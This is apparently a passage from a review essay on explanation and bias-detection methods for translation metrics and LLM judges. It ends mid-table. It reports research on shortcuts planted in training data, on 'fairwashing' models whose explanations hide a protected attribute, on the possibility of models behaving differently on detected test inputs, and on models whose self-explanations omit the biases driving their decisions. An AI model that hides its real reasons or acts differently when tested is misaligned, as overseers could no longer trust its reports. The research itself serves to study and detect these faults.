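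The second algorithm, GloVE, combines many of these explanations. It links the concepts that appeared together, groups similar ones and has an LLM suggest a common label for each group. A separate program estimates how likely each concept is to imply the label, and GloVE merges only the concepts that are likely enough to imply it. After several rounds, it extracts rules of the form "harmful if X, despite Y".

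Gajcin and colleagues call the explanations verifiable and write in one place that CLoVE verifies that its concepts are sufficient to flip the verdict. But no step of the algorithm changes a concept in the prompt and runs the judge again. In step 3, an LLM only checks whether the concept fits the words LIME selected. If LIME selects the wrong words, this check can approve the wrong concept.

Fidelity, measured on seven datasets, is the share of prompts on which the rules and the judge agree. The baseline, GELPE, builds a decision tree from important words.

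| Judge | GloVE | GELPE | Datasets where GloVE agreed more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.71 to 0.98 | 0.22 to 0.71 | 6 of 7, with one tie |
| Llama Guard | 0.57 to 0.97 | 0.61 to 0.99 | 1 of 7, with one tie |

GloVE was clearly better for Granite Guardian, but GELPE agreed with Llama Guard more often than GloVE did on five datasets. Agreement can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. On one dataset, GELPE agreed with Llama Guard 63 percent of the time, but its F-score was 0.08, compared with 0.66 for GloVE.

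GloVE's rules also may not reveal a weakness in the judge they explain. In a robustness test, Gajcin and colleagues put unrelated text around the prompts in one dataset. Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of GloVE's rules rose by 4. The researchers count this in GloVE's favour, but it is a drawback for diagnosis, because a developer who read the rules wouldn't learn that irrelevant text can mislead the judge.

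They also tested whether the rules help people predict the judge's verdicts. Eighteen colleagues saw either GloVE's or GELPE's explanations and predicted the verdict on ten prompts. The GloVE group was right 60 percent of the time and the GELPE group 58 percent, which isn't a significant difference. Participants rated GloVE's explanations as more useful (p = 0.04), but Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that people struggled to understand them. Neither group made predictions without an explanation, so we can't tell from the study whether the rules helped.

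## Testing whether explanations reveal shortcuts and bias

Developers often hope an explanation will reveal a fault they haven't thought to test for, such as undue weight on a name or gender. Explanations can do this only if they reliably show what a model relies on.

Researchers can test whether explanations reveal shortcuts and bias by training a model to use a shortcut, a feature that predicts the correct label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Because they planted the shortcut, they know what a correct explanation should show. Most of these experiments use text or image classifiers, so they provide only indirect evidence about metrics.

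### Shortcuts planted in text classifiers

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts in classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative and Wikipedia comments as toxic or harmless. Earlier studies had found similar faults in real classifiers, some of which largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

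Bastings and colleagues inserted made-up tokens into copies of the training texts and set the labels by one of three rules:

- Single token: one token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- Token in context: these tokens determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The altered copies made each training set 20 percent larger. BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network, learned the rules with at least 99.7 percent accuracy on texts that all contained the shortcut. Models trained without the altered copies scored 50 percent on the same texts, so only the planted tokens could have given the answer. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three rules, so a normal test set would not have revealed the problem.

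The table shows the share of planted tokens that each attribution method ranked at the top for short film reviews. "The top" means first place under the single-token rule and the top two places under the other rules, which each have two planted tokens.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, vector length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
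| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The first two rows use the same gradients but turn them into word scores differently. A gradient has one number for each coordinate of a word's embedding, and the researcher has to reduce these to a single score. For BERT, using the length of the gradient vector finds nearly every planted token, while averaging the numbers finds fewer than half, probably because positive and negative values cancel out. Another team had used averages and found only 12 to 13 percent of single planted tokens in the same reviews, which Bastings and colleagues blame on the averaging.

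No method was best for both networks. The gradient's length worked for BERT but typically found only one of the two tokens for the LSTM. Multiplying the gradient by the input identified single-token shortcuts perfectly in the LSTM but did poorly on BERT. Testing a method on one architecture with one simple shortcut would therefore show little about how well it works elsewhere.

The methods also disagree on real reviews. In one, the word "eastwood" got the highest score from the gradient's length, the lowest from LIME and a middle score from integrated gradients. Someone checking whether the model relied on actors' names to rate films could find support for either answer. The gradient's length, the most successful method for BERT, is also never negative, so it can't show whether a word raised or lowered the output, which a developer also needs to know when a metric reacts to names.

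### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In these experiments, every test text contained the shortcut, and the researchers knew which tokens to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the user does not suspect a shortcut. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and marked one class in the training data with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

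A model counted as spurious if adding the signal to a clean image changed its prediction to the marked class more than 85 percent of the time. It counted as normal if this happened less than 10 percent of the time for every signal and class. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' explanations using a measure of visual similarity. Values above 0.75 mean that two images look very alike, and values of 0.2 to 0.4 only slightly alike. The table gives the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method.

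| What the comparison tests | Images compared | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a known tag (higher is better) | Spurious model's explanation of a tagged X-ray, and a perfect highlight of the tag | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Missing an unknown tag (lower is better) | Both models' explanations of an untagged X-ray | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm (lower is better) | Normal model's explanation of a tagged X-ray, and a perfect highlight of the tag | 0.46 | 0.61 |

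Guided backpropagation was best at finding the tag, but it also highlighted the tag for a model that didn't use it. On untagged X-rays, its explanations for the two models were much the same. Integrated gradients produced explanations that differed between the models, with a weak similarity of 0.35, but a user with only one model can't make that comparison, and a heatmap can't point to a tag that isn't in the image. The methods had trouble detecting reliance on the blurred background even when tested for it specifically.

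TCAV, the concept method, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms. When they tested only other concepts, such as clinical ones, its results for the spurious and normal models were too similar to tell apart.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some participants learned beforehand that the model might rely on spurious signals. Without explanations, both groups gave the spurious model a median rating of 4. With any of three kinds of explanation, uninformed participants gave it a 3, so the explanations made them more doubtful but did not make them reject it. Among informed participants, only those using TCAV rejected the model, with a median rating of 2.

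*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a simple case in which highlighting parts of the input can't show why a model made an error. The model had learned to recognise sheep by a patch that the researchers had added to the training images, and it often labelled sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image, marked the sheep, because the patch that would have changed the prediction was missing from the image. Finding the cause required going back to the training images. A translation metric could have the same fault if it lowered a score because the translation lacked a phrase that human raters had liked. Highlighting any word in the translation would then be misleading.

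*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative verdict of Adebayo and colleagues, stating in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation method when the user does not know the shortcut.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) tested a concept-based explanation method on image classifiers trained with a shortcut that predicted the label for a growing share of the images. As the classifiers relied more on the shortcut, their accuracy on clean images fell, and so did the influence that the method attributed to real concepts. The correlation between accuracy and attributed influence was 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on another. A developer would get a useful warning that the expected concepts had lost influence, but would still have to find out what had replaced them.

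*UNMASK* (2026) looks for shortcuts in text classifiers by having a language model read small batches of unlabelled training texts and propose surface patterns that the task doesn't require. The model also writes short code to check whether a text has each pattern. Another language model then edits texts so that each pattern's effect can be measured. A person doesn't need to suspect the right shortcut in advance, but the first model still has to propose it.

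### Gendered words as the known answer

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used gendered sentences to test explanations against a known answer. They took 1,610 sentences from plot summaries of well-known books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. For example, "She touches the heart of her aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his uncle". They then trained BERT to classify sentences by version. Because the versions differ only in their gendered words, a correct explanation should attribute BERT's prediction to those words and not to "heart".

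One experiment compared versions of BERT that were about equally accurate but differed in how many layers had been retrained. The attributions became more correct as more layers were retrained, especially the embedding layers. Since the attribution methods stayed the same, at least some of the earlier attribution mistakes probably came from associations BERT had learned before this task.

This makes a low score hard to interpret. If BERT associates "heart" with women, an attribution that highlights the word is faithful to the model, but the benchmark counts it as an error. Wilming and colleagues chose this definition because they wanted to know whether attributions match the evidence in the data. Someone looking for bias in a metric might find the highlights counted as errors the most valuable.

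### Deleting the highlighted words

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a metric in actual use, so researchers test highlights by editing the text. If the highlights are correct, removing the highlighted words should change the metric's output a lot, and keeping only those words should leave it about the same.

Both tests need a comparison, because removing almost any words damages a text. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare the highlighted words with random sets of the same size. They first measure how much of the model's output survives when only the chosen words remain:

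retention = (output for chosen words − output for empty text) / (output for full text − output for empty text)

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive and gives an empty text 0.50, a difference of 0.28. With only the highlighted words "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72, which is 0.22 above the empty text, so retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. The calculation is repeated with 50 random pairs of words. If the highlighted pair has higher retention than 46 of them, its win rate is 92 percent. Random highlights would get a win rate of 50 percent.

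The result also depends on how Basu and Chakraborty remove the other words. If they replace those words with words from other texts instead of deleting them, the text stays the same length. In the example, this lowers the probability to 0.61, retention to 0.39 and the win rate to 68 percent, although the model and the highlights haven't changed.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, taking highlights from attention weights and from gradients. In the deletion test, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and highlighting method had a win rate below 50 percent against random highlights, and 14 of the 18 used gradients. In some of these cases, the gradient method highlighted words such as "a" but not "gorgeous". Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 worse than random, but nine had win rates between 45 and 50 percent, so their highlights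 were nearly as good as random ones. GPT-2's gradients did much worse, winning only 29.5 percent of the time on e-SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

Changing the method of removal could reverse the verdict. These are win rates for attention weights:

| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
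| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |

Deletion leaves fragments unlike anything the model saw in training, especially when it removes most of a long review. Replacement keeps the text at its normal length, but the new words can introduce signals of their own. In five of 28 comparisons, the choice between deletion and replacement moved a result across the 55 percent threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. They recommend using at least two removal methods and treating any disagreement between them as uncertainty about the explanation. By that standard, the Qwen result is good evidence, but the first Llama result is not.

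Another test compared the paper's verdicts with those of ERASER, an older benchmark that has no random baseline, by removing whole steps from the written reasoning of larger models. The verdicts differed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those, only ERASER's was favourable. Removing any step tended to damage the answer, so a large effect didn't mean that the explanation had picked the right step.

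On e-SNLI, win rates were almost uncorrelated with how well the highlights matched human annotators' highlights. This supports the earlier warning against treating agreement with annotators as faithfulness.

A high win rate is still weak evidence about whether a judge is biased. It shows that the highlighted words matter more than random ones, but less important words may also affect the judgment. If a judge relies mainly on "gorgeous" and slightly on the reviewer's name, highlights that leave out the name can win nearly every comparison.

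### Reasons that models write themselves

An LLM judge can also write an explanation of its own verdict. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested such self-explanations by whether they help someone predict what the model will do next. A second model sees a question and the first model's answer, then guesses the first model's answer to a slightly different question. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

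gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, for example, the gain is 9/30, or 30 percent.

Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the two questions differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age. The explanations helped for all 18 models tested, with gains of 11 to 37 percent. Average gains by subject ranged from 6 percent for moral dilemmas to 43 percent for diabetes.

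Mayne and colleagues also swapped each explanation for one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes still achieved roughly nine tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply by giving sensible reasons for the same answer.

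Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, which means they led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not actively intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

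These results don't contradict those of Basu and Chakraborty, who mostly tested highlights from small models, whereas Mayne and colleagues tested written reasons from models of many sizes. Both studies also report averages, and explanations can be useful for most predictions while still omitting the attribute that a bias audit is meant to detect.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for exactly these omissions in seven language models that made decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. Their procedure has four steps:

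1. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes attributes that might influence the decision.
2. It edits each application in two ways, once to add or strengthen the attribute and once to remove it.
3. The tested model decides on both versions and gives its reasons.
4. A statistical test checks whether the decision changes in one direction significantly more often than in the other.

An attribute counts as a hidden bias if it passes the test and the model cites it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, but it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where religion changed the decision. In one such case, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejected version and as acceptable in the approved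 one.

In hiring, five of the seven models had a hidden preference for women. The procedure also found preferences that nobody had listed beforehand, including one for formal writing in loan applications. To test the procedure, Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model secret instructions to be biased, and it detected 34 of 40 of these biases. It also correctly excluded all 40 biases that the model was told to state openly.

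Mayne and colleagues found that, in their income dataset, changing a person's race, sex or age didn't make a misleading explanation more likely, while changing education or occupation did. This finding and the previous one can both be correct, though they seem to conflict. A shift of 3.7 percentage points leaves most decisions unchanged, so someone reading an explanation that omits religion could still predict nearly all of them. A bias of that size will hardly change a measure of average usefulness, but it can affect thousands of people if a model makes enough decisions.

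Compressing a model can also affect its explanations. Many developers use quantization, which stores a model's parameters with less precision. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, found that quantization lowered the faithfulness of self-explanations by up to 3.9 percent on average. The drop is modest, but tests of the full model may not apply to a compressed judge.

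### Testing for bias directly

Arcuschin and colleagues found the biases by changing the input and comparing the models' decisions. The explanations showed only that the models hadn't mentioned the biases. A researcher can therefore test a metric for bias by running the comparison without the explanation.

*BERTScore is Unfair* (2022), by Tianxiang Sun and colleagues, tests metrics for social bias and is cited on that topic by Leiter and colleagues. If the reference is "The person is good at cooking", a fair metric should give "The woman is good at cooking" and "The man is good at cooking" the same score, because neither is closer to the reference. BLEU does, because the reference contains neither "woman" nor "man". BERTScore might not, because its embeddings may place "woman" nearer to a sentence about cooking.

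The study found that popular metrics built on pretrained language models were significantly more biased than traditional metrics on race, gender, religion, physical appearance, age and socioeconomic status. The bias depended more on how a metric used its language model (matching words, predicting ratings or computing probabilities) than on which model it used, so a developer can't judge a metric's fairness from tests of the underlying model alone. Adding small trained components, called adapters, reduced the bias while the metrics kept most of their accuracy.

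Quality estimation doesn't use a reference translation, so whether scores are fair has to be judged from the source. For the English sentence "The doctor has finished work", German needs a masculine or a feminine noun, *Arzt* or *Ärztin*, and both are correct. A metric should score them equally, and the GAMBIT+ challenge set tests for this. But if the next sentence begins with "She", only *Ärztin* is correct, and equal scores would be a mistake. People who build such pairs need to check the context first, or the test will count a correct preference as bias.

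Researchers often use names to test for bias in language models that assess people. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models identical résumés with different names and asked several questions, including how qualified the candidate was. It found biases in how the models recommended candidates, and concluded that a single kind of question isn't enough to measure them. A name can also suggest ethnicity, age or class, so a difference in how a model responds to two names isn't necessarily an effect of gender.

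LLM judges that compare two texts can have a position bias, a tendency to prefer whichever text comes first or whichever comes second. To test for it, a researcher shows the judge each pair in both orders. Suppose the judge picks the same text both times in 70 of 100 pairs, whichever comes first in 24, and whichever comes second in 6. Only the last 30 pairs provide evidence about position bias, and a 24 to 6 split would be unlikely if the judge had no preference for either position. Arcuschin and colleagues use the same calculation for their decisions. Averaging the two orders removes the average advantage of coming first, but the 30 inconsistent verdicts are still weak evidence of which text is better.

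Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models, is harder to isolate than position bias, because a researcher can reorder answers without changing a word but can't make another model the author of exactly the same text. One solution is to compare the judge's preferences with people's, as Wedgwood and colleagues did when they found that GPT-5.1 favoured answers from OpenAI models more than human voters did. This gap could arise because the judge recognises related models' writing, shares their preference for certain content, or overlooks faults that it also has. Changing the author label on an answer would test only whether the judge reacts to the label.

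| Design | Bias it can find | Bias it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paired texts that differ in one attribute | The effect of that attribute on the score | Attributes that nobody varies |
| Identical documents with different names | Reactions to what a name suggests | Reactions to dialect, hobbies or other indirect signs |
| The same two answers in both orders | A preference for first or second place | Any preference that stays with an answer in both orders |
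| Judge's choices compared with people's, by author | A stronger preference than people have for related models | A preference that people share |
| Attributes proposed by a language model, then edited | Attributes that no researcher had listed | Attributes that the language model doesn't propose |

Researchers have also begun to automate the search for biases in judges. Arcuschin and colleagues describe concurrent work by Lai and co-authors that starts from a few known biases, such as length, position and an appeal to authority. A language model adds these to answers, observes where the judge fails and looks for related biases. Arcuschin and colleagues' own method needs no starting list, but it edits the case to be decided. Lai and co-authors edit the answer being scored, which is closer to what a metric does.

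These edits can change more than the intended property, as can the rewrites that Reber and colleagues studied. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model check their edits, and it rejected 42 percent of the proposed attributes, but they concede that some faulty edits probably remained.

### Objections to using explanations for fairness

Besides the difficulty of choosing which examples to explain, Balkır and colleagues raise several other objections, mostly with hate speech classifiers in mind.

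One objection to local explanations is that explaining a single example doesn't show how far a problem extends. If a highlight shows that a classifier called a harmless post hateful because it mentions a religious group, the developer still doesn't know whether this happens with every group or only in short posts, which makes it hard to choose a repair. The procedures of Arcuschin and colleagues and of *UNMASK* partly answer this objection and the one about choosing examples, since they propose the attributes automatically and test each one on many texts. But they do so by adding perturbation tests, so the objection still applies to local explanations used alone.

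People may also fail to recognise a bias when an explanation reveals it. Some communities use slurs about themselves in a friendly way. If a classifier flags such a post, the explanation will highlight the slur. Readers unfamiliar with the practice will think this is a good reason to flag the post, so they will miss the bias even though the explanation is faithful. A similar problem could arise with a translation metric that penalises regional German. If the explanation highlighted an Austrian word, someone who didn't know the word would think it was a correctly marked error.

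Some biases also don't come from individual words. Balkır and colleagues mention a privacy technique for training models that lowers accuracy more for underrepresented groups. Comparing error rates across groups would show this, but highlighting words in a text would not. Some unwanted associations are true, such as a learned association between men and an occupation that employs more men than women. People, not explanation methods, have to decide whether such an association should affect a score.

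Developers can also tamper with explanations. Researchers have trained models that rely on a protected attribute while their explanations hide it, a practice Balkır and colleagues call "fairwashing". It works against attribution methods based on gradients or altered inputs. A test with natural paired texts is harder to manipulate because the tester compares the model's scores directly, though a model could still behave differently if it detected the test inputs.

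The last objection is about what fairness means. Most fairness measures are based on outcomes, such as whether two groups have the same error rate. Explanations describe how a model reaches its predictions, and in practice people use them to check whether it relies on words tied to a protected group. Balkır and colleagues doubt that ignoring such words makes a model fair, since other words can carry the same information.

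Jourdan's (2024) doctoral thesis, *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, examined biographies labelled with occupations and found that the standard outcome measures were inconsistent, especially on small datasets, which is a reason not to rely on outcomes alone. The thesis then uses a concept-based explanation method both to describe a model and to help repair it, by finding which concepts in the model's internal vectors contribute most to predicting a sensitive attribute and removing them.

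But this repair makes the model ignore the attribute, which is a version of the approach that Balkır and colleagues criticise. That may be acceptable for an occupation classifier, but it would often cause harm in a translation metric, because a metric with no information about gender couldn't penalise a system for translating "she" as *er* ("he"). The metric has to use gender when the source specifies it and ignore it when the source doesn't.

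### Bias detection as a kind of diagnosis

Bias detection and diagnosis use nearly the same methods. A test that swaps *Arzt* for *Ärztin* works the same way as one that swaps *bekamen* for *wurden*. Identifying position bias requires no moral judgement, because nobody thinks an answer gets better by coming first. It is an ordinary fault in the judge, and the test is the same whether or not we call it a bias.

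Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean only a systematic shift in decisions, and leave it to the user to judge whether the shift is wrong. For most faults in a metric, developers can make that judgment by comparing its scores with human ratings, but this doesn't work for social bias if the raters share it. COMET learns from human ratings, and if the raters gave slightly lower scores to translations with female doctors, a metric that did the same would match their ratings better than a fair one would. A developer who identified faults only by disagreement with raters would then count the bias as accuracy, and might treat removing it as a loss of accuracy.

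## Human studies and automated labelling

Automated labelling is meant to save annotators work, but in 2024 Leiter and colleagues knew of no study that had tried it with explanations of metrics. Researchers have since tested automatic error marks in three roles. Annotators correct them as drafts and can delete the wrong ones. Translators use them as highlights while repairing a text, and may waste time on wrong ones. Developers use them unchecked to train or analyse models, and a model trained on wrong marks may learn the errors.

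### Draft marks for annotators

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) gave annotators translations in which GEMBA, a metric based on GPT-4, had already marked errors. Annotators could delete, add or move marks and change their severity. They then scored the translation, as in ordinary Error Span Annotation. GEMBA tends to mark too much, which suits this purpose because deleting a wrong mark is quicker than searching for a missed error.

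The texts were 207 English segments from WMT 2023, averaging 18 words, each with 13 German translations, one of them human. The researchers hired 21 professional translators, all native German speakers. Two separate groups annotated the pre-filled translations, and about 30 percent of the annotators redid their work two months later.

| Measure | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Time per marked error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |
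| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Marked errors per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two annotators' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correlation with the same annotator's earlier scores | 0.22 | 0.49 |

The time per error fell by more than half, but the time per segment fell by only 10 percent. The main difference is that the annotations with drafts contained over three times as many errors, and GEMBA had supplied most of them. An annotator who accepted every mark without reading would look extremely efficient in the first row. For anyone paying to evaluate a fixed set of translations, the saving is 10 percent. (The 71 seconds also doesn't follow from the other averages, since 58 divided by 0.45 is about 129.)

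The extra marks may be real errors that annotators overlook without help, or false marks that they didn't bother to delete. In a later comparison, highly skilled professionals marked far more errors than WMT's usual annotators, which makes the first explanation more likely. But that comparison used different translations, so it doesn't show how many of GEMBA's marks were right.

### Checking for automation bias

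Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them. Zouhar and colleagues first looked for it by counting how many marks annotators deleted, kept and added as they worked through the task. The numbers stayed about the same throughout, so the annotators didn't become more careless. They could still have trusted the suggestions too much from the beginning.

To test this, the researchers damaged 12 of every 100 translations and left the damage unmarked in the draft. One of them read "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". Annotators marked the damaged words 71 percent of the time with drafts and 56 percent without. However, they scored the damaged version below the original 76 percent of the time with drafts and 86 percent without. Annotators still noticed obvious damage when they had drafts, but the drafts may have made their scores less sensitive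 to it.

Annotators also trusted GEMBA less after seeing a damaged translation. They accepted 84 percent of its marks in the documents just before one and 73 percent in the documents just after, so they apparently noticed when the drafts were unreliable. But errors involving squirrels are easy to spot, so the test provides less evidence about errors like *bekamen*, which look almost right and which a trusting annotator could easily miss.

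Higher agreement between annotators is also weaker evidence of quality than it seems. If GEMBA marks a correct word as a major error, two annotators who see the mark may both lower their scores, and so agree because they were given the same mistake. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to annotators starting from the same marks, but they regard this as an advantage because it directs everyone's attention to the same possible errors.

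A metric's biases can carry over to annotators in the same way. GEMBA, which runs on GPT-4, ranked a GPT-4 translation system first, and so did the annotators who used its drafts. The system may have been the best, but the study can't rule out bias. Zouhar and colleagues suggest using two different language models to write drafts. They also warn against using such annotations to evaluate metrics, because GEMBA would be compared with marks it had helped to make.

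### Skipping translations that look correct

GEMBA found no errors in about 24 percent of the translated segments. In 88 percent of these, the annotators didn't add any, and the average score was 95. Zouhar and colleagues calculated that automatically giving these segments a score of 100, without human annotation, would have cut the cost of the evaluation by almost 25 percent and swapped only one pair of translation systems in the ranking.

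The saving in working time could be smaller, since error-free translations are probably quick to annotate. Skipping segments is also riskier if the aim is to collect marked errors instead of ranking systems. Annotators found errors in 12 percent of the segments that GEMBA marked as error-free. A dataset built with this shortcut would label those errors as correct text, and a detector trained on it could learn to miss the same kinds of errors as GEMBA.

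Pre-filling has since become easy to use. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes an annotation platform that includes it as a standard option. WMT chose this platform for its 2026 evaluation, though Zouhar and Kocmi don't say that WMT used pre-filling. In the newer annotation scheme, described in *Contrastive ESA*, annotators mark the errors themselves.

Zouhar and colleagues found that showing annotators three translations side by side, instead of one, also cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, or 31 percent. The study used English–Japanese translations and different annotators, so the savings aren't directly comparable. But annotation organisers can evidently save considerable time without tying their data to a particular metric.

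### Highlights for translators

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether highlighting possible errors helps post-editors correct machine translations. The study involved 42 professionals working from English into Italian or Dutch. Of these, 24 did the main editing, six edited the texts beforehand to provide human-made highlights, and 12 judged the results. The texts were biomedical abstracts and social media posts translated by NLLB, an open-source model.

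Each of the 24 editors worked in one of four conditions, with three people per condition in each language:

- No highlights.
- Highlights from xCOMET-XXL.
- Highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty. The researchers ran the model ten times with random parts of its network switched off and measured how much each word's probability varied.
- Human-made highlights. A stretch of text counted as a minor error if two of the three earlier editors had changed it, and as a major error if all three had.

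Before the main task, everyone edited a few texts under the same conditions so the researchers could spread fast and slow editors evenly across the groups. After the main task, everyone edited a few more texts without highlights.

No type of highlight made editors consistently faster, and differences between individual editors affected editing times more than highlights did. A statistical model explained 93 percent of the variation in editing times when it included who was editing which segment, but only 41 percent when it did not. In the model with that information, highlights made the Italian editors significantly faster and had little effect on the Dutch editors.

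The type of text also mattered. On biomedical texts, two thirds of the editors who had highlights were slower with them than without, some taking twice as long. On social media posts, the same share were faster, some three times as fast. Sarti and colleagues suggest that a highlighted medical term may lead an editor to check terminology, whereas a clumsy phrase in a post is easy to fix.

Other translators scored the quality of 148 segments before and after editing. Editing improved the translations in every condition, and the differences between conditions were small. However, editors with highlights corrected 16 to 20 percent more of the 13 critical errors the researchers had planted, such as changed numbers and reversed negations. An average quality score can hide this gain, even though a changed number in a medical text may matter more than a dozen awkward phrases.

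### When a highlight causes an edit

Italian editors changed 5 percent of the characters in the translations without highlights and 12 to 16 percent with them. Dutch editors changed less with highlights, going from 14 percent to between 9 and 11 percent. So an edit inside a highlight doesn't prove that the highlighted words contained an error, because the editor might have left them alone without the highlight.

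Sarti and colleagues therefore also compared the highlights with edits by people who had seen no highlights. The table shows how many times more likely an edit was inside highlighted text than outside it.

| Source of highlights | Italian, highlights seen | Italian, not seen | Dutch, highlights seen | Dutch, not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human editors | 4.6 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
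| Translation model's uncertainty | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Random words | – | 1.2 | – | 1.1 |

All the real highlights did better than random ones, even when the editors hadn't seen them, so they point to places that professionals want to change. The Dutch figures fall when editors don't see the highlights, which suggests that the highlights drew edits towards the marked words. In Italian, editors made more changes everywhere when they had highlights, and the figures rise once this effect is removed.

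This also affects anyone who collects post-editors' corrections as error labels. If a translation company shows its editors highlights and then trains a detector on their edits, the detector will partly learn from the earlier highlights. Asking the editors may not reveal this, since most editors in the study said the highlights hadn't influenced them, despite the large difference in the Italian group.

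### Why human-made highlights helped so little

Sarti and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Shenoy and co-authors blamed the lack of benefit from highlights on their poor accuracy. Human-made highlights are a good test of this explanation because they matched people's edits better than automatic ones. The Italian translations edited with them also had fewer remaining errors. But editors didn't find them more useful, and only one person said they made the work faster and easier.

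One reason is that professionals disagree about what to change. Editors who saw the human-made highlights altered only 37 percent of the highlighted characters in Italian and 26 percent in Dutch, and they made about half of their changes elsewhere. These figures somewhat understate the agreement, because an editor who changes *traduttore* (a male translator) to *traduttrice* (a female translator) alters only the end of a highlighted word. Even so, an editor may find a highlight unnecessary when three colleagues would support it.

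Highlights also leave most of the work to the editor, who still has to figure out what is wrong, decide how to correct it, and check the rest of the text for errors that the highlights missed. Some editors said they ended up ignoring the highlights and checking every sentence. One called them "more of an eye distraction". Segments with more highlighted text took longer to edit, which Sarti and colleagues think may reflect the extra mental effort.

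There was also little room for improvement, because most edits already brought the translations close to the highest possible quality score. With three people per condition, differences between individuals could easily obscure a moderate benefit. The study is therefore good evidence against a large general benefit, but it can't rule out a small one. Sarti and colleagues propose combining highlights with suggested corrections. For *bekamen*, suggesting *wurden* would show the editor both what is wrong and how to fix it.

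### Training a detector on its own labels

Some developers want to do without human marks altogether. Popov and colleagues report that their best LLM evaluator finds error spans about as well as experts do, at roughly a twentieth of the cost. In Lyu, Song and Qu (2026), in *Is Human Annotation Necessary?*, a language model learns to detect errors from labels it has generated itself:

1. The model marks the errors in each translation 256 times, with enough randomness that the answers differ.
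2. A program compares each answer with the others using SoftF1, a measure of how well two sets of error spans match.
3. The answer with the highest average agreement becomes the label.
4. The researchers train the model on these labels and repeat the process.

The idea is that an error marked in most of the answers is more likely to be real than one marked in only a few. Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on about 193,000 translations. For comparison, they also trained the same model on human marks for those translations. They tested the models on WMT 2024 data in three language pairs.

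The table shows the human-trained version that ranked translation systems best. The self-trained rows come from a variant that also uses the answer with the lowest agreement as an example of what to avoid.

| Training | Ranking translation systems | Scoring single translations | Marking errors (SoftF1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.518 | 0.874 |
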